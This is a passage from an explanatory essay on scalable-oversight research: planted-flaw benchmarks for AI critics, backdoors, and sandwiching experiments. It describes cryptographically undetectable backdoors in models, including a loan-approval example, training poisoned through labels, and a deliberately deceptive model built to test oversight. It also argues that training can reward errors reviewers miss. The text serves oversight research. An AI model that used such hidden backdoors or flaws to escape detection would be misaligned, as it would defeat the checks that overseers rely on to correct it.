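Leike had defended a stronger version of the idea a year earlier, in an interview that the AI researcher Daniel Filan published as *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Leike said he preferred tampering to expert judgement because it needs no ground truth and works when the task is arbitrarily hard. Filan objected that researchers must still be able to tell real problems from apparent ones. Leike answered that they can verify the reason the altered version is worse, which is a lot easier than judging the whole task. When Filan pressed him,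 Leike conceded that "ground truth" was probably the wrong term, but said there were still ways to become very confident.

Leike's answer is good, but it brings back step 1 of the argument, because verifying why an altered version is worse means confirming the flaw. The task can be arbitrarily hard, but the reason must be easy enough for humans to verify.

### Hard to find and hard to confirm

Perhaps someone planting a flaw could get around this limit by hiding the flaw so well that nobody else could detect it. Cryptography makes something very close to this possible.

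*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model that contains a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can change any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model gives whatever answer the company wants. It could then sell rejected customers a service that guarantees approval.

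The researchers prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the bank cannot detect the backdoor. They have two kinds of construction:

- One works on any model and uses a digital signature scheme, the technique that lets people check who signed a file without being able to forge the signature. Someone without the key can question both the original model and the altered one but has no practical way to find even a single application on which they differ.
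- The other applies to certain simple types of model. The company trains the model in the normal way on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even someone who can inspect the whole finished model and all the training data has no efficient way to tell that it has a backdoor.

A critic reviewing the second kind of model would have no practical chance of finding the flaw, but anyone with the key can confirm it in minutes. For example, the bank picks ten applications the model has rejected, the company makes a tiny change to each, and the model approves all ten. The bank's staff don't need to understand the cryptography to see that something is badly wrong.

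*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors installed only through the labels on training examples, such as by attaching a bad response to every example that contains the trigger. If the model can learn from those examples which inputs should set off the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn this too by rerunning the training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to install this way. The result doesn't cover the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which do not rely on labels. It also assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get.

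Most planters have a much simpler secret, a copy of the original. Suppose someone changes a reading of 4.7 to 7.4 in a table of experimental results. A reader who has only the altered table may be unable to confirm that the number is wrong, whereas the planter can look at the old table. Researchers can therefore use planted flaws to test whether a critic notices something that the evaluators could not check for themselves. But the planter can still confirm these flaws, so they don't reveal how the critic would do where nobody has a key or a copy.

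Natural flaws can also be very hard to find but still possible to confirm. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". Cryptographers trust a system when it survives repeated attempts to break it, so people had looked for these flaws and missed them.

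Two days before the announcement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery, which it had learned of from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and the companies have not published their methods, so the public cannot confirm the weaknesses, but people with access to the details can. Flaws that people have missed for years may therefore be below the verification ceiling, and it would be a mistake to count every flaw that experts miss towards *u*.

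The case also shows that humans can plant fewer kinds of flaws than they can confirm. An evaluator only has to understand a flaw after someone has explained it, but a planter has to understand it beforehand. No human could therefore have planted these weaknesses in a test before someone discovered them.

Some flaws also take more work to confirm than others, even within cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by one of its models. One weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other improves on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. A cryptography researcher's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains why checking the two takes such different amounts of work.

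The HAWK attack comes with code that takes a few hours to break a weakened version of the scheme, which its designers had published as a challenge. Anyone can run the code and check whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack would take about 2⁸⁹ operations, and would first require 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the victim's key. At a billion billion per second, the operations would take about 20 years and the encryptions more than a million years, so nobody can run the attack to check whether it is as fast as the analysis predicts.

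Experts have to check the AES analysis on paper or write it as a proof that a computer can verify. Even then, an expert often has to check that the proof establishes the right theorem. As *some notes about anthropics new results* points out, models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real, so this checking has become the bottleneck. Someone could plant a flaw in either attack. Evaluators could settle a criticism of the flawed HAWK attack in an afternoon, but they might argue about the AES one for much longer.

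### When a model plants the flaw

If humans can only plant flaws they understand, researchers might ask a more capable model to plant flaws instead. The model could put a flaw into the incomprehensible page 200 and write down what it did.

Leike suggests using a planter as strong as the critic. The critic should then, in principle, be able to recognise a flaw that an equally capable model came up with. An audience member at the 2023 talk objected that a critic might detect that someone had edited the text without detecting anything wrong with it. Leike agreed that this could be a problem and added that a model may have a good sense of what a flaw looks like when a model was asked to introduce it.

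A more basic problem arises if people cannot understand the flaw. They can see that the text on page 200 has changed by comparing the two versions, but they have to rely on the planter's claim that the change made it worse. The planter may be mistaken or deceiving them.

Suppose a model labels 100 of its edits as flaws of this kind, but 20 of them are harmless. A perfect critic would report only the 80 real flaws and get a catch rate of 80%, while a worse critic that shared the planter's misconceptions would report all 100 and get a catch rate of 100%. This is most likely to happen when the critic and the planter are versions of the same model, which is also the arrangement that best ensures the critic can recognise the flaws.

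Researchers could check the planter on flaws that people understand. In the audit for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 33 of the 40 errors were valid. Expecting roughly the same share among edits that nobody can check means assuming that the planter is as reliable on material beyond human understanding as on material within it. The experiment is meant to test whether a critic's performance carries over in that way, so researchers would be assuming about the planter what they want to learn about the critic.

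Filan raised a similar worry about training. People might train a critic to write criticisms that merely sound good to them, then use that critic to train the next one, and end up with a system that is very good at producing plausible complaints. Leike considered this a valid concern and proposed to measure it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight method exposes it. That experiment would be valuable, but it would also rely on a planted flaw, since the researchers would know the model was deceptive only because they had made it so.

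Models that plant flaws are still useful where people can check the flaws. They can produce far more flaws than people can, and Leike suggests training them to make the flaws as subtle and severe as possible. A person can then use the model's explanation to verify each flaw, including ones people would not have thought of. Researchers who want evidence about flaws that people cannot verify need other methods, such as checking whether a model's answers contradict each other.

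### What planted-flaw studies do establish

A planted-flaw study can show how often a critic finds flaws of the kinds in the reference, which of two critics finds more of them, and whether evaluators find more with help. These results matter because much of the harm from faulty AI work will come from flaws that people could have confirmed had they noticed them.

A critic's high catch rate does not guarantee that people will judge the work more accurately with its help. Leike describes an experiment that tested this with CriticGPT, which had done well on planted bugs. Evaluators reviewed programs written by a model, some of which had passed a set of tests and some of which had failed. They had to tell which were flawed without running the code or writing their own tests. Evaluators who had the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

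Failure on planted flaws is more informative than success. Somebody understood each planted flaw well enough to explain it, so a critic that misses many of them is missing flaws that people could have acted on. It is unlikely to do better on flaws that humans cannot verify. If it does no better, *w* is at most *v*, and the formula implies that *c* is also at most *v*, whatever the value of *u*. A critic that catches 40% of confirmable flaws then catches at most 40% of all flaws. A high *v* does not guarantee a high *c*, because *c* can be very low even when *v* is 95% if *u* is large.

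The bad news from Litvak's test is that some errors escaped every system. For example, Litvak had removed from one psychology paper the statements about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan before collecting the data) and the assurance that the paper reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system pointed out the omission. A human reviewer who knew to look for the statements could have confirmed in a few minutes that they were missing.

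A low catch rate can have causes other than a weak critic. Some of the planted flaws may not be real, or they may be much harder to find than natural ones, particularly if the people who planted them kept only those that a critic had missed. Researchers can check for both problems by examining the missed flaws one at a time, since whoever planted them can explain what is wrong.

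## Checking whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The formula for a critic's overall catch rate includes *v*, its catch rate on natural flaws that people can confirm. Researchers usually measure the critic's catch rate on planted flaws instead and assume the two are equal. If a critic finds 80% of planted flaws but only 50% of confirmable natural ones, this assumption overstates *v* by 30 points, apart from any error caused by flaws that nobody can confirm. Researchers can check for this overstatement because people can recognise both kinds of flaw and count how many of each the critic finds.

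### The same assumption in software testing

Software engineers relied on this assumption long before AI critics existed. In fault seeding, a method from the 1970s, engineers add known bugs to a program and ask testers to search it. They use the share of added bugs that the testers find to estimate how many of the program's own bugs remain. Suppose an engineer adds 50 bugs, and the testers find 40 of them plus 12 of the program's own. If the testers found the same share of the program's own bugs, 80%, the program had 15 to begin with (12 / 0.8), and 3 remain.

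In general, if testers find a share *p* of the added bugs and a share *q* of the program's own, the estimate is *q*/*p* times the true number. If *q* is only 0.4 in this example, the program had 30 bugs of its own and 18 remain, six times as many as the engineer thinks. The testers would report the same results in both cases. Litvak's method of estimating how many errors published papers contain uses the same calculation, so it can fail in the same way.

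Mutation testing uses planted bugs to grade a program's tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on every copy. The more copies fail, the higher the tests score. Engineers who use this score to judge how well the tests would catch programmers' real mistakes assume that the small changes resemble those mistakes.

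The direct check is to collect natural flaws from the same kind of work and compare the catch rates for planted and natural flaws. This takes more flaws than many studies have. Researchers need about 290 flaws of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 80% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

### Bugs that people had already caught

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on natural bugs as well as planted ones. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT programming answers that a contractor had rated poorly and identified as having a clear problem. These bugs were less severe on average than the planted ones. They were also easier to find. Contractors working without a critic were more likely to cover all the serious problems in their reviews than they were with planted bugs.

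Much of this difference comes from how the researchers collected the two sets. The contractors who planted bugs were supposed to check that a critic sometimes missed them, which made the planted set harder. The natural set contains only bugs that a person had already caught, which made it easier. So neither set is a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes, and both leave out the bugs ChatGPT made that no contractor noticed.

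CriticGPT kept a smaller advantage on natural bugs. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, both over human critiques and over ChatGPT's. Some of the drop may not be due to CriticGPT, since human reviewers do better on easier bugs, which leave less room for improvement.

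CriticGPT was trained mostly on data with planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. Without its search procedure, CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did, but its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. Someone who compared the two critics only on planted bugs might therefore have chosen the one that covered fewer of the problems in ordinary code. The researchers say CriticGPT's critiques were also less comprehensive because this version was more cautious about making claims and ChatGPT had had more training. With the search procedure, CriticGPT was more comprehensive than ChatGPT on both kinds of bug.

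Planted bugs were still good training material. When the researchers trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both natural and planted bugs, according to an automated evaluation by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that contractors' ratings were too inconsistent without a described bug to refer to. Planted flaws can therefore improve a critic while giving a misleading measure of how good it is.

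### Answers once rated flawless

To find natural flaws that people had missed, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". They had trained CriticGPT to criticise code, but most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that another contractor had rated flawless.

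The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general, so the two figures do not show that the critic made people four times as likely to find a flaw. If CriticGPT had reported problems in half of the answers, for example, the 24% would amount to 12% of all the answers. Some contractors may also have accepted a persuasive but mistaken critique, and without a planted flaw there was no record to check their judgments against.

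Even so, the result is useful evidence that a critic trained mostly on planted bugs can find natural flaws that a person missed, including flaws in very different kinds of work. A contractor agreed that each of these flaws was real once the critic had pointed it out.

### Two kinds of bug in the same designs

Comparisons between two sets of flaws are hard to interpret when the work around the flaws also differs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) avoided this problem by using the same hardware designs for both sets. The designs were written in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes a chip's behaviour by specifying how stored values change from one clock tick to the next. Mahmud showed 12 AI models a specification and one piece of RTL code at a time and asked whether the code was correct, with no way for the models to run it.

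For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a natural bug and a version with a synthetic one. The natural bugs were mistakes that AI models had made when asked to write the code. A program had created each synthetic bug by making a single change to the correct version, such as swapping one operator for another. Twelve models judged every version, which gave 504 judgements of each kind of bug. The models missed the natural bug in 28 judgements (5.6%) and the synthetic one in 9 (1.8%). Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than synthetic ones.

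Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out as a single mistake, whereas a model's natural bug is part of code the model wrote to look right. The models rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%), so they were not simply more likely to reject all code when the bugs were synthetic.

The direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact ratio of about three to one. The 504 judgements cover only 42 bugs, so they are not independent, and one weak model can account for a large share of the misses. On the benchmark's main set of 114 designs, Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, made about 30 of the 59 misses. Some other models missed few bugs because they rejected so much code, correct or not. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of buggy versions but rejected 59% of correct ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the best reviewers, missed 3.5% and rejected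 only 1.8%. A model that rejects most code will miss few bugs, whether natural or synthetic, which makes the two kinds look more alike than they are.

Natural flaws need checking too. Mahmud began with 120 designs and looked closely at supposedly buggy versions whose output differed only slightly from that of the correct version. Six had no logical bug and failed the test only because of how the simulator handled details such as an explicit delay in the code. These six accounted for half of all the bugs that the models had supposedly missed. Most models had also appeared to miss between 30% and 50% of the bugs from one code generator. After Mahmud removed the faulty cases, nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's bugs.

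If these cases had stayed in, natural bugs would have looked much harder to find than they are. Mahmud could remove them because someone who knows the hardware language can work out whether two short pieces of code behave the same way.

### Errors with the right form in the wrong place

A planted error can match a natural one exactly and still be a poor substitute for it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small language models to correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They took correct step-by-step solutions and inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of them. After each wrong step, they added the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They trained the models to produce the sentence and the correction, but not the wrong step.

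To make the errors realistic, the researchers first trained versions of the models on correct solutions only and studied the mistakes these versions made. They then wrote a program to make similar mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To test the match for multiplication, they collected 100 flawed solutions from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the point where each solution went wrong. In at least 95% of cases, one of the 10,000 was identical to the model's own wrong step.

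The training still failed to carry over. The researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and recorded whether the trained model recognised it:

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Model-made errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The model-made errors came from the versions trained only on correct solutions. Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the share of errors the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%. When it failed to correct a model-made error, it repeated the error a quarter of the time.

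Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the context of the errors. Their program inserted errors at random points, but a model tends to go wrong at the steps it finds difficult. A nearly identical model will probably find the same steps difficult and the same wrong answers plausible.

These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the tasks were toy problems, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how a current critic would do. The explanation matters most when the critic and the writer are versions of the same model, as they often are. Someone who plants flaws in such a model's work puts them in places that suit the planter rather than where the model would have gone wrong.

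### Learning from real errors

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, had more success with errors in data tables. Developers often test error-detection programs on errors that another program has inserted by rule. In a table of films, an older program called BART might change "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX", a mistake that people rarely make. Liu and colleagues instead trained a language model, TableEG, on real errors that people had labelled in 12 datasets. TableEG might replace the title with another film's or change a running time of 142 minutes to 521.

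The researchers compared how each method changed values with how real errors had changed similar values. TableEG scored 78% for similarity, BART 49%, and GPT-3.5, without special training, 50%. This score depends on TableEG's own internal representation of text, which may raise TableEG's result. The researchers also compared where in the table the errors occurred, which does not depend on that representation. The overlap with real errors across columns was 82% for TableEG and 35% for BART in a dataset of flights, and 40% and 16% in a dataset of beers.

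Error-detection programs scored about the same on TableEG's errors as on real ones, for nearly all datasets and programs. This is the most relevant result for planning a critic study, because critics need to score about the same on planted flaws as on natural ones. The experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that this matters more than whether the planted flaws look natural.

Two features of this task probably helped. Most errors in tables come from typing, missing entries and merging files, not from the reasoning of the program that must detect them. People can also check a cell against its true value, so TableEG had many labelled errors to learn from. Its lead over the other methods shrank on datasets it had not seen in training, and it cannot learn about kinds of error that nobody has labelled.

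Researchers can also create conditions in which a model is likely to make errors, instead of imitating its errors. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of tests for programs that detect false or unsupported statements by language models, calls such errors semi-natural. One test, PsiloQA, withholds information that a model needs to answer a question, so the model often makes something up. The errors are the model's own, but too many are of the kind that missing information causes. Someone also has to check the answers and mark the errors, which is unnecessary when the errors are planted. Belikova and Rykov caution that a program that scores well on fully synthetic errors may not do as well on natural ones.

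### How models plant flaws in papers

Models can now plant flaws in much longer and more technical work. To build the 713 flawed papers in *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the text of 623 machine-learning papers. Each model listed a paper's main claims, changed one or more passages to undermine each one, and explained each error. Xi and colleagues told the models to make each flaw conceptual, consistent with the surrounding text, and detectable from the paper alone.

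Most errors did not survive the checks that followed. The table shows how many were left after each step.

| Step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model inserts errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| The model removes invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| The model removes errors it considers too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| A program removes edits that it cannot match to the original text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
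| The model searches the altered papers, and the researchers discard every error it finds | 1,560 | 632 |
| The researchers discard papers that no longer compile | 1,287 | 468 |
| The researchers keep one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

Xi and colleagues then checked errors in 59 papers by hand. They judged 53 of Gemini's 59 errors and 57 of GPT-5's 59 to be valid. The rest mostly restated an assumption or highlighted a limitation already in the original paper.

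*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* uses a similar process for 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A program lists places where an error could go, one model writes the errors, and a model from another company removes those that look like typing mistakes or do not make the paper wrong. The audit found that 33 of 40 errors were valid, and the problem cases were mostly changed numbers and altered empirical claims. Because the sample is small, the true share of valid errors could plausibly be from about two-thirds to nine-tenths.

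The best score on *FLAWS* in 2025 was 39%, whereas in 2026 GPT-5.5 found 72% of the errors in the newer benchmark when it ran inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks a paper passage by passage. Models improved in between, but the gap does not measure their progress, because Xi and colleagues removed every error that the planting model could find again, and the newer benchmark has no such step.

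The mix of errors also affects the score. The same system found 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to mathematical notation and numbers. If nine-tenths of the planted errors had been experimental and the rest small changes, it would have scored 81%. With the proportions reversed, it would have scored 51%. Researchers who know how common each type is among natural flaws can correct for this by weighting each type's catch rate by its natural frequency. The correction assumes that planted and natural flaws of the same type are equally hard to find, and it cannot account for types that nobody planted.

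There is some evidence that such types exist. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also compares AI comments with human reviews of real conference papers. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as complaints that its contribution was not new. The benchmark plants no errors of this kind, so an AI reviewer that never made such complaints could still get a perfect score. However, the complaints are reviewers' opinions, not confirmed flaws.

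How many planted flaws get caught can also depend on which model planted them. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), three models planted bugs in programs, with the same instructions and the same types of bug to choose from. Other models then fixed, on average, 83% of the bugs planted by GPT-5.1-Codex, 76% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A catch rate measured with a single planter could therefore have been very different with another.

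### What the filters leave out

Filtering makes planted flaws more reliable, but each filter also restricts them further to flaws that people can confirm. This is clearest for programs, where *Precise Debugging Benchmark* keeps a planted bug only if it makes the program fail a test. That rule leaves out any bug the tests cannot detect, however serious. Natural bugs are not selected this way, and those that reach users have often gone undetected by every test the developers wrote.

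For research papers, a model decides whether an error is valid, but researchers have reason to trust its decisions only because people checked a sample of them. The process therefore still favours errors that auditors can recognise. The instruction in *FLAWS* that readers must be able to detect the error from the paper alone has a similar effect. It excludes, for example, a result that looks reasonable on paper but that nobody could reproduce.

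Filtering for difficulty can also raise the share of edits that are harmless. Suppose a model makes 1,000 edits, of which 980 are real errors and 20 are harmless. The researchers discard every error that a second model finds, which removes 95% of the real ones and leaves 49. The second model has nothing to find in the harmless edits, so all 20 may remain, and they now make up 29% of the set instead of 2%. Harder tests therefore have a greater need for people to check the remaining edits. The hand check by Xi and colleagues suggests that *FLAWS* largely avoided this problem, since nearly all of GPT-5's surviving errors were valid, but nobody could have done such a check on errors that people cannot understand.

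A planted error can be real without being typical. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* acknowledges that its audit supports only the claim that the errors are real. The models that wrote and filtered the errors may share habits with the models under test, so the benchmark may contain many mistakes that language models catch easily. Its catch rates would then overstate how well models catch the mistakes that matter most to experts. McAleese and colleagues had hoped that training models to plant subtle bugs would produce bugs closer to natural ones. Wu and colleagues simply asked language models to insert errors, and found that the models often announced the mistake or made an implausible one.

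Comparing planted flaws with natural ones does not remove the limit either, because somebody must first have recognised the natural flaws. A contractor had already noticed each bug in CriticGPT's natural set, and Mahmud's bugs had made a test fail. Papers that their authors later withdrew are another source, but their known errors are also ones that somebody found. These comparisons can show that planted flaws resemble the natural flaws people know about. Even natural flaws that people could confirm but have not yet noticed may differ from the known ones.

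### Why the mismatch may grow

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors in AI-written research will increasingly be ones that reviewers fail to notice. Training on reviewers' feedback makes errors like the ones they notice less likely, but it doesn't discourage the errors they miss and may even reward them.

To see how this would affect a planted-flaw study, suppose a model's work contains 50 obvious flaws and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Each round of training removes the flaws that reviewers catch and leaves the rest.

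| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Reviewers' catch rate on these flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 5 | 45 | 18% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 40.5 | 11% |

The work has improved, from 100 flaws to 41. But if researchers keep planting obvious and subtle flaws in equal numbers, reviewers will still catch 50% of the planted ones. The planted score, which was accurate before training, is therefore more than four times too high after two rounds. The same would happen to a critic's score if developers used the critic's help to decide which work to reward, because the remaining flaws would be ones the critic had also missed.

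Real training does not delete flaws one by one, and Bowkis and colleagues argue for their claim without measuring it. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues gives the argument some support, because training on human judgements led evaluators to accept more of the model's wrong answers. But we cannot tell from a small model on a timed reading test how quickly the effect would grow in research.

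Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people would not think of. For example, an AI system might write a test of whether another model is scheming and call the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and therefore unlikely to plant it. The mistake is easy to confirm once someone points it out, so a critic could help a great deal with mistakes like this. But testing the critic on flaws that people thought up would not show whether it helps with them.

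Planters can try to keep up by imitating the latest natural flaws, but they need examples that got past the reviewers, which are the hardest to collect. Any comparison also applies only to the models that produced the natural flaws. Most of Mahmud's natural bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model family. To rely on planted bugs to test a critic of a newer model's code, researchers would first need to collect that model's bugs and repeat the comparison.

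## Using experts as the reference

In most of the studies so far, the evaluators could confirm a flaw once a critic pointed it out. In a sandwiching study, the evaluators are non-experts who cannot do this. Experts score their judgements afterwards to show whether non-experts can judge soundly what they cannot verify themselves.

### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed this design in 2021. The name "sandwiching" refers to the model, whose ability lies between those of two groups of people. Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure, which has four steps:

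1. Researchers choose a task that experts do better than the model and that the model does better than non-experts.
2. Non-experts use the model to get answers they can rely on. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
3. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts score the result.
4. If the experts find failures, the researchers change the method and start again.

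Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on discredited studies and uninformed posts. A group of non-clinicians would try to get only sound advice from it, perhaps by accepting only the answers that it gives consistently and for consistent reasons. Clinicians would then check how well this had worked.

The method eventually has to work on the first attempt, without experts to correct it. Its score on a new task is therefore more informative than its score on a task that researchers used to improve it.

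Suppose a critic tells a history student that a proposed drug would break down in the stomach, and the student has to decide whether to believe it. The student can't confirm the flaw, but a chemist can say afterwards whether the student decided correctly. The study still can't test oversight of flaws that an expert can't verify, and experiments with planted flaws have the same kind of limit.

### The first experiment

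Bowman and colleagues tried the design with a 52-billion-parameter chat model on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The exam questions came from MMLU, a collection of tests in school, university and professional subjects. The reading questions came from QuALITY and were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

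| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people's combined answers, with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The researchers relaxed Cotra's design in several ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it or look inside it. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which helped participants learn what worked but would be impossible in real oversight. They excluded from the results one person from each group who did better alone than the model did, because that person didn't count as a non-expert in this experiment.

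People using the model were often overconfident. Their combined answers reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong.

The two tasks also test different things. Participants in the reading task lacked time, not knowledge. They could ask the model for a quotation, search the story for it and see whether it supported the answer. On the exam questions, participants often lacked the knowledge to check the model's claims, so this task is the better test of how people judge claims beyond what they can verify.

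### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought that participants had done well partly by cross-examining the model. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants sent more messages on exam questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's group repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

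Long conversations may not have caused the mistakes, since people probably ask more about harder questions. But the pattern fits people answering the question themselves when they know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could do. Participants alone got 57.2% of the exam questions right, and each question had four options. Suppose they knew the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guessed the rest. Then

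*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.572

which gives *k* = 0.43. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If participants had copied its answer to every question they did not know, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Their actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because questions that people cannot answer are probably harder for the model too. Still, people could have beaten the model by this much without ever evaluating one of its arguments.

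On questions that people cannot answer, the strategy is only as accurate as the model, so its advantage shrinks as people know fewer of the answers. If the questions were so hard that participants knew only 5% of the answers, the same strategy would give 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.572, or 59%, which is barely better than the model alone. If the model knew everything the participants knew, the strategy would give no advantage.

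The reading questions showed no such pattern. Nobody could know the answers without consulting the story, so the strategy would have been useless there.

### Two experiments on deference

Recchia and colleagues then tested oversight on questions that few participants could answer alone. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The model's direct answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. People scored 55% alone and 71% after the chat, which looks like successful oversight even though they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

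An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives enough detail to show where people did worse than the model. The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, and people got 72 of those right. The overall score implies that they ended up wrong or undecided on about 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right, so they lost more correct answers than they gained by departing from the model's answers.

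Some of the 72 successes look like real oversight. In 40 of them, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. In 20 others, the model argued for the right answer during the chat, despite getting it wrong earlier.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before chatting with it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong. Overall, they scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%. The others scored 69%, significantly worse than the model.

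The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were usually but not always right. They then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The group with the research questions scored 73% and the other group scored 74%. In total, the participants spent about 1,700 hours on research, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer without doing any.

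They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. This is weak evidence if you don't know where to look for a contradiction, and GPT-4's research questions often did not help with that. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

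Both models are now old, and the researchers tested only simple methods on questions with two options. They say their results reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. But the experiments show how easily researchers can mistake deference for oversight.

### A control condition that exposes deference

Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with open consultancy, in which the evaluator sees the model's own answer and may accept it. When they wrote, they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which a method had beaten this control.

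Earlier studies often used an easier control, in which the model had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always defers to such a model scores 50%. A method that raises the score to 70% looks useful, even if the model's preferred answers are right 75% of the time.

Researchers can also test for the mixed strategy directly. Before offering any help, they record each person's answer and confidence. Then they calculate the score each person would have gotten by keeping the answers they were sure of and copying the model's answers to the rest. Scores on questions the model got wrong are especially useful, because copying the model always gives a wrong answer there. But a method that made people reject everything would also do well on those questions, so researchers need to report how often people rejected correct answers too.

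### Expert notes on what is wrong

An evaluator can correctly reject a piece of work for a reason unrelated to its real flaw. To check the reason as well as the verdict, researchers need an expert's description of the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides such descriptions for five collections of long answers and arguments, on subjects including medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban.

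Some of the errors are a model's own. The medical collection contains GPT-4's answers to 319 exam questions, most of them wrong according to the answer key. Two clinicians reviewed each answer without seeing the key. They could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. For another collection, models wrote arguments on both sides of questions in law, surgery and Lojban, and at least two people with relevant expertise checked every sentence. One of the Lojban reviewers had chaired the committee that defines the language.

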